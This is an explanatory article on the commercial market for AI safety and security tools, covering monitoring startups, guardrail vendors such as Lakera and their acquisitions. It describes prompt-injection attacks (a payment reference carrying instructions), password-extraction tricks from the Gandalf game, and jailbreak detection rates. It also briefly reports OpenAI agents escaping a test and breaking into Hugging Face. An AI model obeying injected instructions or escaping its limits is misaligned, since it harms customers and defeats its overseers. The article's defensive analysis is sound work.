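# For-profit AI safety startups and the commercial market for safety tools

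## What safety companies sell, to whom, and with whose money

For-profit AI safety startups sell tools and services for keeping AI systems from causing harm. A few date from about 2018, but many more appeared after 2023, once ordinary businesses had begun to build products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some sell software that filters a chatbot's output. Others attack a model to find its weaknesses, or certify and insure the finished product.

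Researchers often use "safety" to refer to risks such as models deceiving the people who train them or helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies that buy safety products usually worry about more immediate problems, such as a chatbot leaking account details. Most commercial spending is labeled AI security, which means protecting AI systems against misuse and attack. The central question about this market is how much the researchers' concerns overlap with the buyers'.

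### A bank's agent, from training to daily use

A bank might want an AI agent for customer service, a program built on a language model that answers questions and carries out requests. According to The Business Times' *DBS rolls out agentic AI to 350,000 corporate clients* (2026), the Singaporean bank DBS gave one to those clients in July 2026 and planned to let its retail assistant block and replace cards before the end of the year.

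The bank will probably rent its model from an AI developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains general-purpose models. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well, and nobody knows in detail what most of those numbers do. Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model. One of its tools is the probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal signals as it runs and estimates whether some property, such as harmful intent, is present. A probe needs access to those signals, but a bank that rents a model over the internet sees only the text going in and coming out, so the natural customer is the developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a November 2026 agreement under which the interpretability company Goodfire analyses OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own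 researchers.

The bank then has to fit the rented model to its business. Gradient Labs' *The Largest-Known AI Agent Deployment In Banking* (2026), a vendor's account of its own product, describes this work at a European digital bank with around 10 million users. The company gave the agent more than 1,200 help articles, plus 700 pieces of guidance, drawn from thousands of old support conversations, that only experienced staff had known. Any of these additions can introduce an error, such as the wrong fee for a premium account, that testing the model alone would not catch. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a report on a Singaporean pilot that paired companies using AI with outside testers, likewise says that most testing has focused on models, while customers depend on the whole application.

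Testers look for those errors before release by running an evaluation, a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do. A tester might collect a thousand customer questions with known answers, run them through the agent and score the replies. Scoring is difficult because a correct reply can be worded in many ways. In one case from the pilot, described in the AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI chatbot* (2025), the tester used a second language model to judge replies, alongside older text-analysis techniques and human specialists. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reported that the organisers concluded they needed human experts at every stage. Companies selling such evaluations therefore need to hire more experts as they take on more work, as consultancies do, and can't expand as easily as software companies.

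Red teaming is less orderly, with testers acting as attackers and trying to make the agent fail. On a bank's agent they would certainly try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model reads. For example, a fraudster could send a customer one penny with an instruction to the agent in the payment reference. When the customer later asks about recent payments, the model reads the instruction and may follow it, because language models do not reliably separate instructions they should follow from text they should only report.

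Once the agent is live, customers will type things nobody tested. A guardrail is software that checks each customer message before it reaches the model and each draft reply before it reaches the customer, and blocks any that fail. Gradient Labs' guardrails look for prompt injection, anything that amounts to financial advice, sensitive information and complaints. The company counts 9 million guardrail runs at this one bank, but that figure doesn't show how many harmful replies the guardrails blocked, or how many harmless ones. DBS expects its two assistants to handle more than a million chats a month, so a guardrail that wrongly stopped one chat in 200 would block more than 5,000 legitimate chats a month.

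Monitoring (vendors also say "observability") tracks inputs, outputs and errors over time, so it can reveal a slow change that no single message would show. Agents, which act as well as talk, have made these records more important. According to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed industry sources, US banks need to record which systems an agent entered, what it did there and whether a person approved. They are moving those records out of the agent's reach and reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a malfunctioning agent. Some of this extends access controls the banks already had, so a startup selling monitoring competes with its customers' own engineers.

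All of these products serve people inside the bank or the developer. Regulators and insurers cannot see inside these companies and have little reason to take their word. Audit, certification and testing against a standard, together called assurance, give such outsiders grounds for trust. The accounting firm PwC independently tested a Standard Chartered tool that drafts emails to clients. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2026) works with the London assurance company Advai on trials of AI at Barclays, UBS and other firms. The trials take place in live markets with real customers (Retail Banker International, 2026).

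### Who buys, and what they pay to avoid

Enterprises that deploy AI pay for safety tools mainly to avoid costs they would bear themselves. In an early example from 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a bereaved traveller, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced fare after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. A single claim of that size would not justify buying software, but an agent can give the same wrong answer to every customer who asks.

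Leaks cost far more, with the average data breach in financial services costing $6.3 million according to IBM (2026), which studied 602 organisations that had suffered breaches. IBM sells security products, so it has an interest in large figures. Joos (2026) reported that, in the same data, 92% of firms with an AI-related incident lacked adequate access controls, and the incidents rarely began with the model itself. If that is right, much of what enterprises need is ordinary computer security applied to a new kind of program.

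Companies also buy safety tools to avoid having to shut down their AI systems. KESQ's *69% of financial institutions have pulled the plug on an AI chatbot* (2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of more than 500 financial-services leaders by Sinch, which sells customer-messaging software. The rate was even higher among firms with the most developed controls. This could mean that controls do little, but it could equally mean that firms with good monitoring notice failures that others miss, and the survey cannot settle which. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told Mother Jones in *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) that very few companies deploying AI know how to test it well.

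AI developers are a much smaller group of buyers, and they have large safety teams of their own, but those teams are not independent. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help to validate the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. OpenAI went further in the November 2026 agreements. Besides Goodfire, it admitted Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, three organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or hidden misbehaviour, and offered them training data, source code and talks with its engineers. Some months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and California sued the company over that and other incidents in the same period as the agreements. OpenAI itself tied the agreements to a promise it had made under a White House accord. An outside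 report can help a developer in that position avoid lawsuits and harsher regulation as well as accidents.

Governments buy protection for their own systems, much as banks do. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, describes a handful of infrastructure companies working to let the US government use AI with secret material. Governments also want independent evidence of what the strongest models can do. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body, had found a way round all the model's safeguards after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had to take the company's word for it. Such institutes do some of the same work as private testers.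 OpenAI's answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) list the British and American institutes as outside testers of an earlier model, alongside METR, Apollo Research and the company Pattern Labs.

### Harms that fall on everyone else

If a bank's agent leaks account details, the bank pays, and a guardrail vendor can use the likely bill as a sales argument. But if the underlying model helps a stranger write malware that shuts down a hospital, the loss falls on the hospital and its patients, who have no contract with the bank or the developer. Economists call this an externality. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it to pollution, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of systems that generate fake intimate images, where the product's price doesn't reflect the harm to victims. If a safeguard costs $1 million a year, saves its buyer $400,000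 and saves strangers $5 million, it is worth having, but a buyer who considers only its own finances will turn it down. Research adds a further difficulty because knowledge is close to a public good. One person's use leaves no less for others, and it is hard to keep those who did not pay from benefiting. A published method for making models more honest helps every developer, so each has reason to wait for another to fund it. A company can keep the method secret and charge for it, but then fewer models improve.

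*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly describes safety research as having high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others. It suggests that public grants remain essential, and that compulsory insurance might also help by making AI firms or their insurers pay into shared research.

Some of the gap appears even where paying customers bear the whole harm. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that rents a language model to several competing firms. Each firm's cost per unit is

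c = a + b / N^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets how much accidents add, β how easily training reduces them, and N the effective amount of safety training data. The provider supplies some of that data for everyone and each firm can add its own. The order of moves is what matters. The provider spends on safety first, then bargains with each firm over the fee, and so pays the full cost of its safety work while recovering only part of the value. If a further $1 of safety work were worth $2 to the firms and the provider could win back 40% of that in fees, it would get 80 cents and not bother. Competition pushes the firms the other way, to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. This is theory, with no data on real companies, and Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of it, which is where one would expect the shortfall to be worst.

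Investors in the field reply that safety has become a good business before. Geoff Ralston, who founded the Safe AI Fund to back such startups, points to cybersecurity, which he puts at $300 billion a year. But the analogy is strongest for harms that the customer bears, and in *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston grants that the profit motive alone is unlikely to solve existential threats from misaligned systems. Courts and regulators can extend the market to harms that fall on others by making developers pay for them, which gives developers a reason to buy tools that prevent them.

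### Venture capital and legal forms

Most for-profit AI safety companies rely on investors' money at first. Venture capital funds raise money from wealthy individuals and institutions and use it to buy shares in young companies, expecting a few large successes to cover many losses. A startup sells shares in rounds, usually at a higher price each time. The seed round funds a first product, and later rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on, fund growth.

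A company's valuation is the price that a funding round implies for the whole company. LMArena, which ranks AI models, raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, including the new money, according to *AI Safety*, a page from New Market Pitch, which sells market reports. On those figures, the new investors received about 9% of the company. They get their money back at an exit, usually when another company buys the startup or when its shares go on sale to the public.

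An ordinary company's directors answer chiefly to its shareholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also for-profit and can sell shares, but its directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit can charge for its work, but it cannot pay out a surplus or sell shares to a venture fund. In AI safety, nonprofits usually depend on grants.

Venture investment in AI is much larger than grant funding for AI safety. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and a startup incubator in AI safety, estimates the venture total at about $190 billion in 2025. In an essay urging people to found companies, it notes that one young AI company raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest safety grantmakers give in a year. BlueDot argues that revenue tests founders' ideas in a way that grants do not, because founders learn they were wrong if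 nobody buys the product. It even defends mission drift, the gradual move from a founding purpose towards what pays, on the ground that the original purpose was often misconceived. The argument has some merit, since researchers can spend years on a problem that no one has. But sales measure what customers want, and customers mostly want protection from harms that they would bear themselves. A startup founded to prevent harms to other people could therefore drift far from that purpose while its sales remained strong.

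The histories of particular companies are worth following closely because contracts and acquisitions usually show who paid, and for what. It is harder to establish whether a purchase reduced the dangers that safety researchers worry about, and revenue is poor evidence that it did. Better evidence would be a developer changing a training run, or holding back a model, because of what an outside company had found.

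## Robust Intelligence, Fiddler and Arthur: model monitoring before chatbots

Between about 2018 and 2022, a first group of startups sold monitoring for models that produced a score. Lenders used such models to estimate the chance that an applicant would default, card issuers to estimate the chance that a payment was fraudulent, and employers to measure how closely a job applicant resembled people who had done well. These models learn from past cases and get worse when new cases stop resembling them. They don't crash when this happens, so a lender keeps making loans and may find out a year later that too many were bad.

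Robust Intelligence, Fiddler and Arthur were among the best known of these startups, alongside Arize, TruEra and WhyLabs. Arthur launched in 2019 to help companies detect drops in their models' accuracy, according to Parsers VC, a database of startup investments. Krishna Gade built Fiddler on tools he had developed as an engineer at Facebook. Robust Intelligence started with software that tested a model before release by feeding it corrupted or unusual records to see which ones made it fail.

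Banks were natural customers because US regulators already expected them to check their models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It covered almost any quantitative method that a bank used to make decisions, from a simple formula for loan losses to a neural network. Regulators expected a bank to keep a list of its models, have people who had not built a model challenge its reasoning, compare its predictions with results, and monitor it for as long as it was in use. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says that banks and their service providers relied heavily on this framework.

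Banks did not have to buy software to follow SR 11-7. A large bank could do all of this with its own statisticians, and many did. A monitoring company could save those statisticians time by producing charts and reports that they would otherwise have made by hand for each of several hundred models.

### Data drift and the stability index

A bank can check a credit model by comparing its predictions with what borrowers did, but borrowers can take a year or more to default, and the bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Monitoring companies therefore looked for an earlier sign of problems, called data drift, a change over time in the data that a model receives.

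To detect drift, the software first needs a summary of normal data. WhyLabs made one with a free tool called whylogs. According to BigDATAwire (2022), it used a technique that Yahoo had designed for analysing web logs, which summarises a large dataset by estimating its statistical shape. A bank could then compare this month's summary with the one from the training data.

A common way to put a number on the difference, long familiar in credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the training data into bins, such as bands of credit score, and sorts the new data into the same bins. The index is then

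PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the expected share of cases in bin i, taken from the training data, aᵢ is the actual share in the new data, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that a lender uses three bands:

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Actual − expected | ln(actual/expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.105 | 0.005 |
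| High | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.130 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so every product is positive or zero and a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. By convention, analysts treat an index below 0.1 as stable, investigate between 0.1 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model above that. With a total of 0.13, the analyst would investigate, starting with the low band because it contributes almost two-thirds of the total.

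The index can reach 0.13 whether or not the model is wrong. The lender may have advertised to riskier customers, in which case the model could be scoring them correctly. Or a data supplier may have changed how it records income, so that good customers now get low scores. The index can also miss a real failure. If a recession makes the same sort of applicant more likely to default, the index stays near zero while the model badly underestimates the risk of default.

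Small samples also cause false alarms. With ten bins and only 100 new applicants, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09. The cut-offs are rules of thumb, and a bank that applied them to a small loan product would waste a lot of its analysts' time.

### Fairness and explanation reports

Besides drift charts, vendors sold two other kinds of report. The first, a fairness report, compared a model's decisions across groups. If a lender approved 60% of men and 42% of women, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.70. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign in hiring. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in ways that matter to the decision, but a bank can use it to see where a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer is likely to look.

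An explanation report broke one score into parts. US lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and a model with hundreds of inputs doesn't supply reasons. If a model puts an applicant's risk of default at 12%, against an average of 5%, the software might attribute four of the extra seven points to missed payments, two to high card balances and one to a short job history. Different methods can divide the same seven points differently, so these reports describe the model's arithmetic and are a poor guide to why someone would fail to repay. The reports still sold, and Vanian (2021) reported in *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager’s ‘explainable A.I.’ startup* that Fiddler had raised $32 million, with Lockheed Martin and Amazon's Alexa Fund among the investors.

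Fairness reports are an exception to the rule that buyers pay only to prevent harms to themselves. An unfair rejection mainly hurts the applicant, who isn't the vendor's customer. Lending and employment law turned that harm into a legal risk for the bank or employer, which created a market for the reports.

### Why the measures did not carry over to language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the monitoring companies' customers wanted to build products on language models. Most existing measurements were of little use for these products. A stability index needs values that software can sort into bins, but a chatbot produces paragraphs. Vendors can convert a paragraph into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning and look for drift in those numbers. But an alarm may only show that customers have started asking about a new credit card, not whether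 the replies about it are correct.

A credit model's prediction can also eventually be checked against a label, the record of whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A summary of a customer's complaint has no such label, so a person or a second model has to judge each one, which costs money for every reply and introduces errors. Fairness reports, which compare decisions across known groups, were also hard to produce for conversations, because most conversations contain neither a clear decision nor a record of the customer's group.

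Hostile users were the hardest problem. A chatbot's user can type instructions into the model, which a loan applicant could not do to a credit model, even if he lied about his income. The attacks that matter are also too rare to show up in an average. If attacks double from one message in 10,000 to two, and the analyst gives them their own bin, the stability index rises by about 0.00007, less than a thousandth of the level at which anyone would investigate. Yet one of those attacks might extract a customer's account details, and stopping it requires a guardrail.

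The companies could reuse the software they had built around their measurements, which recorded a model's inputs and outputs, raised alerts and produced reports for managers. They also had customers who trusted them with sensitive data. The older models remained in use, for example in banks' loan approvals. But investors were now interested in language models, and all six companies followed them into that market.

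### Six companies after November 2022

Robust Intelligence moved furthest towards security. By 2024 its main product was a guardrail sold as an AI firewall (CX Today, *Cisco to Acquire Robust Intelligence, the AI-Focused Security Startup*). Cisco, the networking company, had invested two years earlier, and many of its customers wanted to launch generative AI products but had held back over security. Cisco announced on 26 August 2024 that it would buy the startup, and the deal closed on 24 September (Cisco, *Fortifying the future of security for AI*, 2024). Cisco did not disclose the price. Lazar (2024) wrote in *Cisco Acquires Robust Intelligence for AI Security* that Cisco planned to build the technology into its own security platform to stop threats such as prompt injection. Other security vendors later bought guardrail companies such as Lakera for similar reasons.

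Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, had bought TruEra a few months earlier. Two of TruEra's founders, Anupam Datta and Shayak Sen, had spent six years on the underlying research at Carnegie Mellon University. Snowflake (2024) announced the purchase on 22 May, again without giving a price. Constellation Research's *Snowflake Q1 mixed, acquires assets to evaluate, monitor LLMs* describes it as a purchase of technology and employees, which usually means that the buyer wanted the team and the code more than the business. According to Ghoshal, at least 37 staff moved, including all three founders, and TruEra had raised about $43 million. That same week, Snowflake's talks to buy Reka AI, which trains language models, had collapsed after Snowflake reportedly offered around $1 billion.

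WhyLabs no longer operates as a business. In 2024 it relaunched its platform to monitor the security of generative AI in real time, according to GeekWire, as quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple appears to have acquired WhyLabs, a Jeff Bezos-backed AI security startup* (2025). On 23 January 2025, it made the whole platform free for anyone to download and run, and told existing customers that the hosted version would stay up until 9 March, giving them about six weeks to run it themselves or find another supplier (WhyLabs, 2025). Apple had bought the company without announcing it. GeekWire's *Founders at Seattle startup WhyLabs join Apple following under-the-radar acquisition* reports that the founders took engineering, design and product jobs at Apple, and that the deal appears on a European Commission list of technology acquisitions. The price is not public. Apple seems to have wanted the people,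 since WhyLabs gave its product away.

Arthur and Fiddler are still independent. Arthur raised $42 million in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, so it had money to spend just as its product became less popular. In 2023 it released Shield, a firewall for language models, and Bench, a free tool for comparing them. In AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), Arthur has the same chief executive, Adam Wenchel, and helps companies find the AI agents their staff are using and apply rules to them.

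Fiddler has made a similar turn and now sells what it calls a control plane, a single layer from which a company can watch and restrict all its agents. The product includes Fiddler's own scoring models, so customers don't have to pay for an outside model to judge every reply. Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C* (2026) announced $30 million in new funding in January 2026, and the company puts its total at $100 million. The round was slightly smaller than the $32 million round of 2021, although startups usually hope to raise more each time. Fiddler also says that its revenue more than quadrupled in 18 months, a claim CIO Influence carried, but this is hard to judge without a starting figure.

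Arize did far better than the others. Like them, it had sold monitoring for older models. It then added tools to trace what agents do and score their output, including a free version called Phoenix that many developers adopted. According to NAND Research's *Dynatrace Acquires Arize* (2026), Arize's platform dealt with problems that conventional software monitoring does not cover, such as made-up answers and drift in a model's behaviour. In August 2026 Dynatrace (2026), which monitors companies' ordinary software, agreed to buy Arize for $915 million, about $815 million in cash and the rest in share awards for employees. The sale closed on 1 October.

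### The size of a market built on compliance

The Arize sale gives the best evidence of how much this generation earned. Dynatrace's finance chief said Arize brought $25 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions), according to MarketBeat's *Dynatrace Sees AI Customers Consuming Its Platform at Twice the Rate*, a machine-written report of remarks by Dynatrace executives. The source is weak, but the figure fits the company's forecasts. In its results for the quarter to September, Dynatrace (2026) expected Arize to add about two percentage points to growth in the financial year ending in March 2027. On a base of roughly $2.05 billion, that is about $41 million, which is plausible from a $25 million start if Dynatrace sells Arize's tools to some of its own customers over the winter.

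The $25 million in revenue includes whatever Arize earned from language models and agents. Arize, one of the most successful companies in the field, must therefore have earned less than that from monitoring credit, fraud and similar models, even after more than six years. Dynatrace paid about 37 times Arize's revenue and cited the growth it expects in AI agents as the reason. The undisclosed prices are weaker evidence about the market, because Cisco and Snowflake are large enough to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a startup without having to publish the figure.

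The need to comply with regulation created these sales but probably also limited them. Once a bank has enough monitoring to satisfy its examiner, it has little reason to pay for a better product. Its own staff can also do much of the work. The number of banks is fixed, and regulators decide which of them the guidance applies to.

On 17 April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and a third bank regulator, the FDIC, withdrew SR 11-7 and issued new guidance. The Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) says the guidance should be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) points out that the regulators left out generative and agentic AI, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", though other AI models remain covered. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many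 questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece, complains that bankers must now work out the risks of agents for themselves. Consumer and privacy law still apply to a bank's customer-service agent. But the new guidance covers the bank's credit model and not its agent, so a vendor selling agent monitoring has to persuade the bank that the agent could cost it money.

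## Lakera: guardrails for enterprises and their sale to security vendors

Lakera sold a guardrail to companies building on language models, the same kind of product Robust Intelligence had turned to. David Haber, Mateo Rojas-Carulla and Matthias Kraft founded the company in 2021 and ran it from Zurich and San Francisco. On 16 September 2025, Check Point, an Israeli security company best known for its network firewalls, announced that it would buy Lakera (Check Point, 2025). Security vendors bought at least seven other AI security startups that year.

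### A game that collects attacks

A company training a guardrail needs many examples of attacks, preferably ones that worked. Lakera got them from a free online game called Gandalf, which it opened in May 2023. The game gives a language model a secret password, and the player tries to talk the model into revealing it. Each level adds a stronger defence for the player to get around. For instance, if a filter blocks any reply containing the password, the player can ask for it backwards.

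The password also solves a labelling problem. Researchers often can't tell whether an attack succeeded, so they ask instead whether the prompt looks malicious. A Gandalf player who enters the right password has shown that the attack worked, so nobody at Lakera has to judge it. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) counted more than a million players and over 40 million prompts and password guesses. In mid-2025, Lakera told customers that its daily updates drew on 100,000 Gandalf attacks a day.

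Every player in this data is trying to get a password. Someone trying to make a bank's agent change the account number on a payment may write quite differently. Pfister and colleagues, who worked at Lakera, acknowledge this gap.

### How a guardrail handles a message

When a customer writes to a bank's agent, the bank's software first sends the message to the guardrail and waits for the result. The bank can build this step into the agent or leave it to a gateway, a program that all traffic to the model passes through. Apache APISIX, a free gateway, can send Lakera the customer's message, the model's reply or both. If the bank chooses both, the gateway checks the reply only if the message has passed.

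The guardrail checks customers' messages as well as the web pages, documents and database search results that an agent takes in, any of which can carry a prompt injection. In the product's current manual, *AI Guardrails*, Check Point tells buyers to screen this material even when it comes from a trusted source. The guardrail processes only text, so unlike Goodfire's probes, it works with a rented model.

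Check Point combines fixed rules with trained classifiers and language models. Rules work for text with a fixed format, such as a card number. Attacks vary in form, so a classifier trained on earlier attacks estimates the probability that a new message is an attack. In a sample response published by LiteLLM, which makes another gateway, Lakera's classifier scores a message 0.999 for prompt injection and 0.0 for jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules).

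Someone then has to decide how high a score justifies a flag. Suppose a user writes, "Ignore my last question and show me the instructions for closing an account." The request is innocent, but attackers use some of the same words, so a classifier might score it 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail flags the message. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lets it through, along with any real attack that scores 0.6. Check Point's customers choose among four levels. At L1 the guardrail flags only what it detects with very high confidence, and at L4, which the company labels "paranoid", it flags nearly anything suspicious. According to Check Point's *Policies*, L4 is the default.

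The bank also decides whether to block a flagged message, ask the customer to confirm the request, or let the message through and keep a record. A sensible way to start is "detect" mode, in which the guardrail records what it would have flagged but blocks nothing. Lakera also built a simulator that shows how each level would have treated a company's past traffic. A bank might learn that L3 would have stopped 400 messages last week and L4 would have stopped 9,000. Its staff would still have to read a sample of those messages to estimate how many were attacks.

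These checks add a delay, because the model can't start until the guardrail has answered. Check Point claims a delay of less than 50 milliseconds for Lakera's product. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of guardrails, measured 210 milliseconds from a server in the United States, including network time. General-purpose language models took between 0.44 and about 2.5 seconds to do the same job. At 210 milliseconds, checking both the message and the reply adds less than half a second, which few customers would notice in a chat. But an agent that read 20 documents and checked them one after another would wait more than four seconds for the checks. Checking replies also means that the bank can't show a reply word by word as the model writes it, unless it accepts that the start of a bad reply may reach the customer.

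### How many flags are correct

A detection rate of 95% sounds good, but it doesn't tell a bank how many of its flags will be real attacks. That also depends on how rare attacks are. The share of flags that are correct is

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

where p is the share of all messages that are attacks, TPR (the true-positive rate) is the share of attacks that the guardrail flags, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of legitimate messages that it flags by mistake. The top of the fraction counts correct flags and the bottom counts all flags.

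Waibl and two colleagues, none of whom sells guardrails, tested 33 systems from 17 developers. For prompt injection, they used two public collections totaling 2,228 prompts, 1,766 of them harmless. Lakera Guard, in its default setting, had the highest detection rate. PIGuard, a small detector that anyone can download, came second with far fewer false alarms. The table applies their results to a bank that receives a million messages a month, of which one in 1,000 is an attack. It also includes the rates that Check Point advertised when it announced the purchase.

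| | Lakera Guard, as tested | PIGuard, as tested | Lakera, as advertised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (TPR) | 95.6% | 92.1% | 98% |
| False-alarm rate (FPR) | 14.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Attacks caught, out of 1,000 | 956 | 921 | 980 |
| Legitimate messages flagged, out of 999,000 | 143,856 | 2,997 | 4,995 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.7% | 23.5% | 16.4% |

With Lakera's default setting, the bank would flag about one legitimate message in seven. It would catch 35 more attacks a month than with PIGuard but flag about 141,000 more legitimate messages, or roughly 4,000 for each extra attack, which a bank is unlikely to accept. Even at the advertised rates, five flags out of six would be mistakes, because legitimate messages are so much more common than attacks. If one message in 100 were an attack, the three shares of flags that are real attacks would rise to 6%, 76% and 66%. A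 bank that doesn't know how often people attack its agent therefore can't tell how likely a flag is to be correct, and it should probably ask the customer to rephrase before doing anything harsher.

The test is a little unfair to Lakera. Check Point warns customers that its default policy runs every guardrail at L4 and will produce many false alarms until they adjust it. Waibl and colleagues probably tested that policy, since they describe the setting only as the default. If they did, email addresses or unfamiliar links, which the policy also flags, may have triggered some of the false alarms. A bank that chose L2 would see fewer false alarms and miss more attacks, but these results don't show how many more.

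Results also vary widely with the test data. For *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025), Palit and Woods built a set of 500 prompts at the University of Edinburgh, about three-quarters of them malicious. Lakera Guard detected 50% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 5.7%. When they put each application's own instructions in front of the prompt, detection rose to 71% and false alarms to 14%. On a public collection, one of the two that Waibl and colleagues later used, Lakera Guard detected 71% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. Palit and Woods suggest that the public attacks were simpler and that vendors may have trained on them.

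LLM Guard, a free tool from Lakera's competitor Protect AI, did even worse on a difficult test in which some of the harmless prompts contained language typical of attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that LLM Guard caught none of the attacks when the threshold was set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, and about three in 1,000 when it was set to allow them on 5%.

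Lakera has advertised false-alarm rates as low as 0.1% to 0.2%. According to *Gate AI* (2026), a paper about a competing product, those figures come from Lakera's own internal benchmark. The competitor has an interest in saying so, but vendors choose their own test data, so both companies' advertised rates deserve little weight. A bank would learn much more by testing a product on a month of its own traffic.

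Jailbreaks are harder still to screen. Lakera Guard detected 95.3% of harmful jailbreak requests but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests in the same style, such as an ordinary question written in a code that attackers use to get past filters. Waibl and colleagues count these as false alarms because they want to measure harmful intent. A bank might not consider them false alarms, since few of its customers have a good reason to ask about their balance in code. They would matter more for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users play games and write fiction. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, used as a guardrail, detected 90.5% of the harmful requests and flagged 15.9% of the harmless ones, but it took 1.25 seconds per prompt and cost about a dollar per 1,000 prompts.

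### Persistent attackers and layered defences

Attackers who can repeatedly adjust their attempts have defeated many published defences. Vendors reply that several layers of protection still make attacks take more effort, and Lakera's own game provides some evidence for this.

In autumn 2024 the company ran a version of Gandalf that assigned defences at random to 15,448 players. The defences included a filter for particular words, a second language model that judged each exchange, and a long set of instructions telling the model what not to do. When Pfister and colleagues tried the final prompt from each session against all three, only 14.5% of the attacks failed against every defence. The defences caught different attacks, so combining them helped. Players on the level that combined them had all beaten the three defences separately, but between 2.9% and 6.4% got the password, depending on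 the model's task.

Lakera's researchers also calculated that the combined defence would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past all three defences if the application had ended each session after three flags, because players usually triggered some flags before finding a successful prompt. Strict defences can also make an application less useful to real users. Long defensive instructions made the model's replies noticeably shorter even when it refused nothing.

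This supports the vendors' claim about cost, but a bank should be careful about relying on it. A fraudster who can open another session gets three more flags. If there are many attackers, a few percent of them is still a lot of people, and one may be enough to empty an account. A guardrail is most useful when the agent behind it can't do much damage anyway, for example because it needs a person's approval to move money.

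Guardrails cover some of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers. *BELLS-O* included 100 test requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Lakera Guard flagged 98. But these were direct requests, which a bank's customers rarely make. The developers of the strongest models have more reason to worry about such requests, and some build their own filters. Anthropic uses its Constitutional Classifiers to protect its own models and doesn't sell them separately. Waibl and colleagues left out loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, because they thought a test of such filters couldn't measure it.

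### Who bought whom

Most buyers already sold a product that inspected a company's traffic, computers or code.

| Startup | What it sold | Buyer | Buyer's main business | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Model scanning, guardrails | Palo Alto Networks | Network and cloud security | 2025 |
| Invariant Labs | Guardrails for agents | Snyk | Finding flaws in code | 2025 |
| Prompt Security | Guardrails, control of staff use of AI | SentinelOne | Protection of computers | 2025 |
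| Aim Security | Guardrails, control of staff use of AI | Cato Networks | Corporate networks | 2025 |
| CalypsoAI | Guardrails, red teaming | F5 | Managing traffic to applications | 2025 |
| Pangea | Guardrails for developers | CrowdStrike | Protection of computers | 2025 |
| Lakera | Guardrails, red teaming | Check Point | Network firewalls | 2025 |
| SPLX | Automated red teaming | Zscaler | Filtering of internet traffic | 2025 |
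| Cyata | Finding and controlling agents | Check Point | Network firewalls | 2026 |
| Enkrypt AI | AI security and compliance | Anaconda | Software for data scientists | 2026 |

Unlike the other buyers, Anaconda isn't a security vendor. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) describes the purchase of Enkrypt AI, reported in August 2026, as a way to add security and compliance to a platform that companies use to build AI products.

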